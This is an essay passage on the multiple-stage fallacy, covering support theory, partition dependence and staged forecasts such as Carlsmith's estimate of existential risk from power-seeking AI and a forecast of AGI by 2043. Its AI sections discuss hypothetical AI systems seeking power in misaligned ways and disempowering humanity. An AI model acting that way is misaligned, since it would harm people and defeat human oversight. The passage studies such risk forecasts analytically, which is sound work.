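Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong, estimated the probability of each and calculated the chance of avoiding them all. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

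Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each estimate assuming that nothing earlier in the list had gone wrong. For example, he assumed that society had not collapsed when he estimated the chance of the cryonics organization going out of business. The original post said this in a footnote, which he thought Yudkowsky might have missed.

Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and called this a real weakness of the method. He had tried to allow for it. When he estimated the chance that simulating his brain would be too expensive, he assumed that a society able to attempt it would have very cheap computers. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out a deeper problem. Kaufman's numbers gave freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and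 successful, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop revival technology. Adjusting about 30 estimates for every explanation of this kind is close to impossible.

Kaufman also denied that he had ignored other routes to success. He put the chance of reviving the body itself, instead of scanning the brain, below 0.1% because the preservation chemicals are toxic. He did admit to an error with middling probabilities. His first version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. A later version reduced these and dropped the steps that were almost certain to succeed. As for motivation, he had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

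This answers the charge that Kaufman multiplied unconditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that his conditional probabilities were high enough. Several commenters objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate just for having stages. Their objection is logically sound. The chain rule is a theorem, so a critic has to identify a stage that is unnecessary or has too low a conditional probability. But Yudkowsky recommended avoiding this style of reasoning altogether, which makes sense only if it usually leads people to worse estimates.

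### Unpacking causes and unpacking obstacles

According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded the revised cryonics model as an "unpacking" trick. Unpacking means replacing a general event by a list of the ways it could happen, which tends to raise its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that people find for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

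support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People usually judge an event more likely when its possibilities are listed than when it is described in general terms, because the list reminds them of possibilities or draws their attention to them. Judging each item separately raises the total further. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged the components separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

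The longer description led to better estimates here, since about nine in ten American deaths have natural causes. Unpacking a description can correct errors as well as create them.

Doctors are subject to the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average of 50%. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

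In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes:

- He dies in the hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves the hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for more than one year but less than ten (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

These add up to 164%, and each average was higher than the rate in published data. When medical students judged only whether the same patient would survive the hospital stay or die there, the two averages added up to 99%, so doctors don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. The total goes well above 100% only when people leave several alternatives grouped together. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports the same pattern in other medical cases, whether people answered on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or both.

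Listing the ways an outcome could happen makes that outcome seem more probable, whether it is success or failure. Kaufman's model listed ways cryonics could fail, so it may have made cryonics look less likely to work than it was. The probabilities multiply just as they do for stages. If ten independent problems each have a 1% chance of ruining a project, it has a 90% chance of avoiding them all. Someone who gives each problem 5%, because 1% sounds too confident, would estimate a 60% chance.

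Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to unpack the alternatives to a favored diagnosis to reduce overconfidence, and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The same advice would help with a staged forecast. A forecaster who lists thirty ways for a plan to fail should also look for ways people might repair or work around a failure.

Lists with numbers attached can have the reverse effect. People who learn the probability of each of several routes to an outcome can come to see the outcome as less likely, apparently because some of them do not add the figures up. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports six experiments that traced part of this effect to a small share of participants who gave very low answers. The effect weakened when the experimenters helped people understand the information. So a reader who sees ten routes at 2% each may remember the 2% rather than the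 total.

### How the question divides the possibilities

The wording of a question can also change the probabilities people give, even when it adds no causes or obstacles. Someone who knows little about a subject may divide probability equally among the possibilities that come to mind. They might give Sunday a probability of 1/2 if asked "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?", which has two answers, but 1/7 if asked "Which day next week will be the hottest?", which has seven. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

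In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. They randomly gave 603 Americans one of two wordings for the same events. The table shows the average estimates.

| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests all the alternatives | Equal shares among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
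| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| IBM shares rise more than those of 29 other companies | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The hottest day falls between Monday and Friday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 60% | 48% | 10% |

All the differences were in the predicted direction, including the one for Monday to Friday, where equal shares give more than 50%. The evidence was clear for the job and the two weather questions, weaker for lacrosse and absent for IBM. Similar shares of people would also bet on IBM with the yes-or-no wording (21%) and the other wording (24%). Ding and Feldman considered the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies they repeated supported the original findings. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003.

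Partition dependence may help explain why people give middling probabilities to stages, since each stage is a yes-or-no question. Splitting the probability equally between yes and no at each of six stages gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which is the result Silver's numbers imply. Splitting it equally among the 17 main Republican candidates would have given Trump 6%. A person who knew nothing about the candidates could therefore have arrived at Silver's 50% for each stage, though this doesn't show that Silver chose it out of ignorance.

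But the pull toward 50% is limited. Even with the yes-or-no wording, 34% of participants gave Sunday a probability close to 1/7, while only 19% gave one close to 1/2. Still, small shifts compound over several stages. The difference in the job question was 12 percentage points. Raising each of six estimates by that much, from 50% to 62%, raises their product from 1.6% to 5.7%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* predicts that the pull toward equal shares is strongest when people know least, so it should matter more for unfamiliar events than for next week's weather.

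### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Splitting a quantity into parts can help people estimate it. To estimate how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year, someone can multiply the number of smokers by the cigarettes each smokes in a day, and then by 365. If one guess is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that this kind of multiplication made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made estimates less accurate.

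In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions, which show how likely a quantity is to fall in various ranges, instead of single best guesses. Splitting the quantity into parts improved neither the accuracy of these distributions nor their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched how often people were right.

Neither result shows how well people multiply the probabilities of stages. Errors in the stage estimates have less room to cancel, because no probability can exceed 1. An estimate for a stage with a true probability of 95% can be far too low but only slightly too high. If a forecaster avoids high probabilities at every stage, the errors all make the forecast too low, and adding stages makes it worse.

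Kaufman argued that splitting a forecast into stages helps on the whole, because it makes people think through the steps and avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about plans. His main example was the conversion funnel, in which a company estimates what share of people will complete each step on the way to a purchase. He said these estimates do much better than a single guess at the final rate. But unlike a forecaster estimating Trump's chances in 2015, a company can measure each step on many customers, and its figures for later steps are already conditional because they cover only people who completed the earlier ones.

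One commenter on Kaufman's post had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research program that ran forecasting tournaments, and recalled that its top forecasters used stages "all the time". This suggests that people can forecast well while using the method, but not that the method improved their forecasts. Yudkowsky's evidence that the method does harm is also weak. As Kaufman pointed out, he gave only two examples, and one was the cryonics model, which nobody can yet check against the outcome.

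## Multi-step estimates of AI risk and AI timelines

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. It also makes and carries out plans, and its picture of the world includes what it could gain from power over people.

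Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Content, partly in Carlsmith's words | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
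| Alignment difficulty | It will be "much harder" to develop APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but which are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
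| Catastrophe | "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but modest changes to the premises have a large effect. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 65%, and high-impact failures to 80%, more than triples it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.167

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his estimate to above 10% but didn't break the new figure down by premise.

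### Whether the 5% was too low

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in his report, and he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he put high-impact failures at 65% because, if incentives are strong and alignment is hard, people are probably already building dangerous systems that they are tempted to deploy.

It is less clear that Carlsmith conditioned enough. Nate Soares reviewed the report, and Carlsmith answered him point by point in Soares and Carlsmith (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares argued that a hidden factor probably connects the premises, so the later probabilities should be close to 1. Carlsmith partly agreed, and suggested that this factor might be very rapid growth in AI capabilities or general incompetence in how societies respond. He was also considering revising the disempowerment premise,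 because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed. But he saw no reason for all the premises to share a cause, since the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives.

The premises are also not all necessary, so their product is a lower bound, as Carlsmith acknowledged. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. He suggested adding one or two percentage points for such cases, which implies that his premises cover roughly 70% to 85% of the risk. When Soares pressed him, he replied that such cases accounted for nowhere near half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, the total would be only about 10%, so they alone can't explain why Soares's estimate was above 77%.

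Soares suspected that Carlsmith's numbers were too moderate. Assigning a moderate 50% to every step gives about 1.6% with six steps, as in Silver's forecast, and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares then tested himself on two versions of the argument. He gave the steps of the three-step version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His estimate was eight points lower with the extra steps, even though he was watching for the error.

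Carlsmith's results hardly changed with the number of steps. His own three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. This is weak evidence in his favor, because he had tried to make the versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His better defense is that some claims do require several things to happen. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery requires three unlikely events, and describing them as one event hides this. Carlsmith thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and, when one factor drives several premises, making that factor its own premise.

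### What the reviewers' numbers show

Open Philanthropy commissioned several reviews, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects them with each reviewer's probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. The table compares these with a few of the individual reviews, including those of the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosopher David Thorstad, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both later worked on *AI 2027*.

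| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
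| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Lifland's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 30%, so using six steps does not force everyone to a low number. But two of the rows fit the objection. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. Neither gap proves the objection, because Kokotajlo's overall estimate may include catastrophes that the premises leave out, and the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

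The breakdown does show where people disagree, which a single overall number would hide. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, where their figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But if those premises held, they put the probability of high-impact failures followed by disempowerment at about 1%, compared with his 26%. Their 40% for the last premise, that such a loss of power would be a catastrophe, is a different sort of disagreement, because Carlsmith considers that largely a question of ethics.

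Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of his figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can be useful for many goals without most agents pursuing it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Supporting the argument for catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity. This is a fair demand, but a weak argument for a premise does not show that the premise is almost certainly false. Justifying a figure of 0.1% requires positive evidence that alignment will be easy.

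### The 2025 dispute over the 80%

In 2025, Yudkowsky cited the report in a discussion of Buck Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) on the forum LessWrong, calling it a multiple-stage fallacy "that involved only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter pointed out that this misdescribed the premise, which reads "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems". The premise requires more than someone trying to build such systems, and an APS system is defined much more narrowly than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

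He still thought the number was too low, and offered to bet that people would spend more than $1 billion a year building such systems. The commenter who had corrected him put the premise at 90% or perhaps 95%, because some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time APS systems were feasible. Carlsmith had left a 20% chance that the premise was false for a similar reason, that collections of specialized systems might do most of the work.

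The dispute has little effect on the result, since raising the 80% to 100% changes the estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%. While defending the wording, the commenter made the more damaging criticism that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. If so, the calculation should not multiply by this premise's probability.

### What events have changed

Events up to late 2026 bear most directly on Carlsmith's premises about timelines and incentives. AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks as agents, and companies spend enormous sums on making them more capable. If those two premises were certain, his other figures from 2021 would give a risk estimate of 9.9%, close to the level he reached in 2022. A much higher estimate would require higher probabilities for the later premises.

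Faster progress may itself be a reason for such a change. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070, because people would have more time to prepare. A forecaster who now expects AI sooner should therefore reconsider the difficulty of alignment and the chance of correcting failures, as well as the first probability in the calculation. Small failures by today's agents provide some evidence about alignment, but none has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage, so there is little direct evidence about whether societies would contain failures on that scale.

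### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used the same method to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) set a high bar for AGI, requiring it to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The paper listed ten necessary events, each conditional on the earlier ones.

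| Necessary event | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| People invent cheap, high-quality robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
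| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They acknowledged that multiplying so many probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and considered whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or failed to condition each step on the earlier ones. They thought they had done neither. Their estimates assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and would face a higher risk of war and restrictive regulation.

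One commenter objected that the steps were not separately necessary. For example, if algorithms turn out far more efficient than the brain, AI can be cheap without extraordinary chips. If success depends on the total of five independent factors, each equally likely to be above or below average, the probability that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the probability that their total is above average is 50%. The commenter later withdrew part of this criticism because the essay does discuss AI much more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs, but still did not see what the separate figures for algorithms and learning were supposed to add.

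Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the 60% was the probability of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. They called higher figures "completely reasonable", but said 20 years was a short time and AI scientists had often been overconfident. Their 40% for fast learning is harder to defend because, as the same commenter pointed out, a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once and combine what they learn. An AI system may therefore need less time to learn a skill that takes a person years.

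Critics also asked why AGI would not speed up the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that nobody can count on AGI to help build the computers needed to train the first AGI. They had instead conditioned their estimates on its likely predecessors, such as better narrow AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. This answer is correct for those computers but less convincing for robots and mass production, which could come after the first AGI. If capable but expensive AGI arrived in 2030, it would have 13 years to help with both.

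The deadline is still far off, but AI progress since 2023 is highly relevant to the steps for algorithms, learning and cost. AI systems already do many kinds of office and programming work, often for much less than a person would charge. Setting these three steps to 100% raises the estimate only to about 10%, because the other seven multiply to that figure. The boom in data-center construction is evidence for the step on chips and power. Software progress is weaker evidence about robots, unless automated research also speeds up robotics. If the first three steps were certain and the robot and chip steps were each 80% likely, the estimate would be 24%, and most of the remaining doubt would come from the five ways that progress could be derailed.

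### Multiplying the conditions for survival

People who expect a catastrophe can make the same mistake in reverse, by listing many things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares gave an example to show how much the choice of side matters. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares did not endorse these numbers.)

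Put next to Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, this leaves 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for. Humanity either suffers such a catastrophe by 2070 or it doesn't, so at least one of the two calculations must be badly wrong. Carlsmith replied that survival does not really require all three conditions. If humanity still had a 50% chance when one or more of them failed, its total chance would be 61%:

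0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.61

Lifland made a related criticism of the report from the pessimists' side. He argued that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe leads to lower estimates of risk than asking how they might reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

In a stronger version of the pessimistic argument, developers must solve many separate safety problems, all at the first attempt. If there are ten independent problems, each 80% likely to be solved, the chance of solving them all is about 11%. If a single cause determines whether all ten are solved or none are, the chance is 80%.

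A LessWrong discussion of this argument compared AI safety with image generation. A skeptic could once have argued that a program would have to get hands, birds and color combinations right, and that nobody could solve so many problems at once. But the problems were connected, and programs can now draw all these things. One reader objected that developers had not solved these problems on the first attempt. Early image generators were bad, and people could improve them gradually because a bad picture does no harm.

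Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had used a similar comparison in a list of gaps in the case for AI risk. A face looks wrong without a nose, and someone might have expected AI to produce faces with such important parts missing. In practice, systems trained on photographs learn the parts together, and Grace suggested that they might learn human values in the same way. Soares objected that producing typical examples is easier than pursuing a goal to an extreme without distorting it. He asked whether the most facelike image possible, by an AI system's own standard, would look human. Grace thought AI risk was still a reasonable concern despite the gaps, but did not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. One reader, who put the risk at 80%, suggested listing the obstacles that remained in each of her hopeful scenarios.

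Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how many attempts people will get at solving the safety problems. Carlsmith expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which developers can limit what each one does and learn from its failures. Soares expects few useful warnings because he thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be close to being able to kill everyone. If he is right, a mistake could be impossible to correct, but the safety problems could still share a solution.
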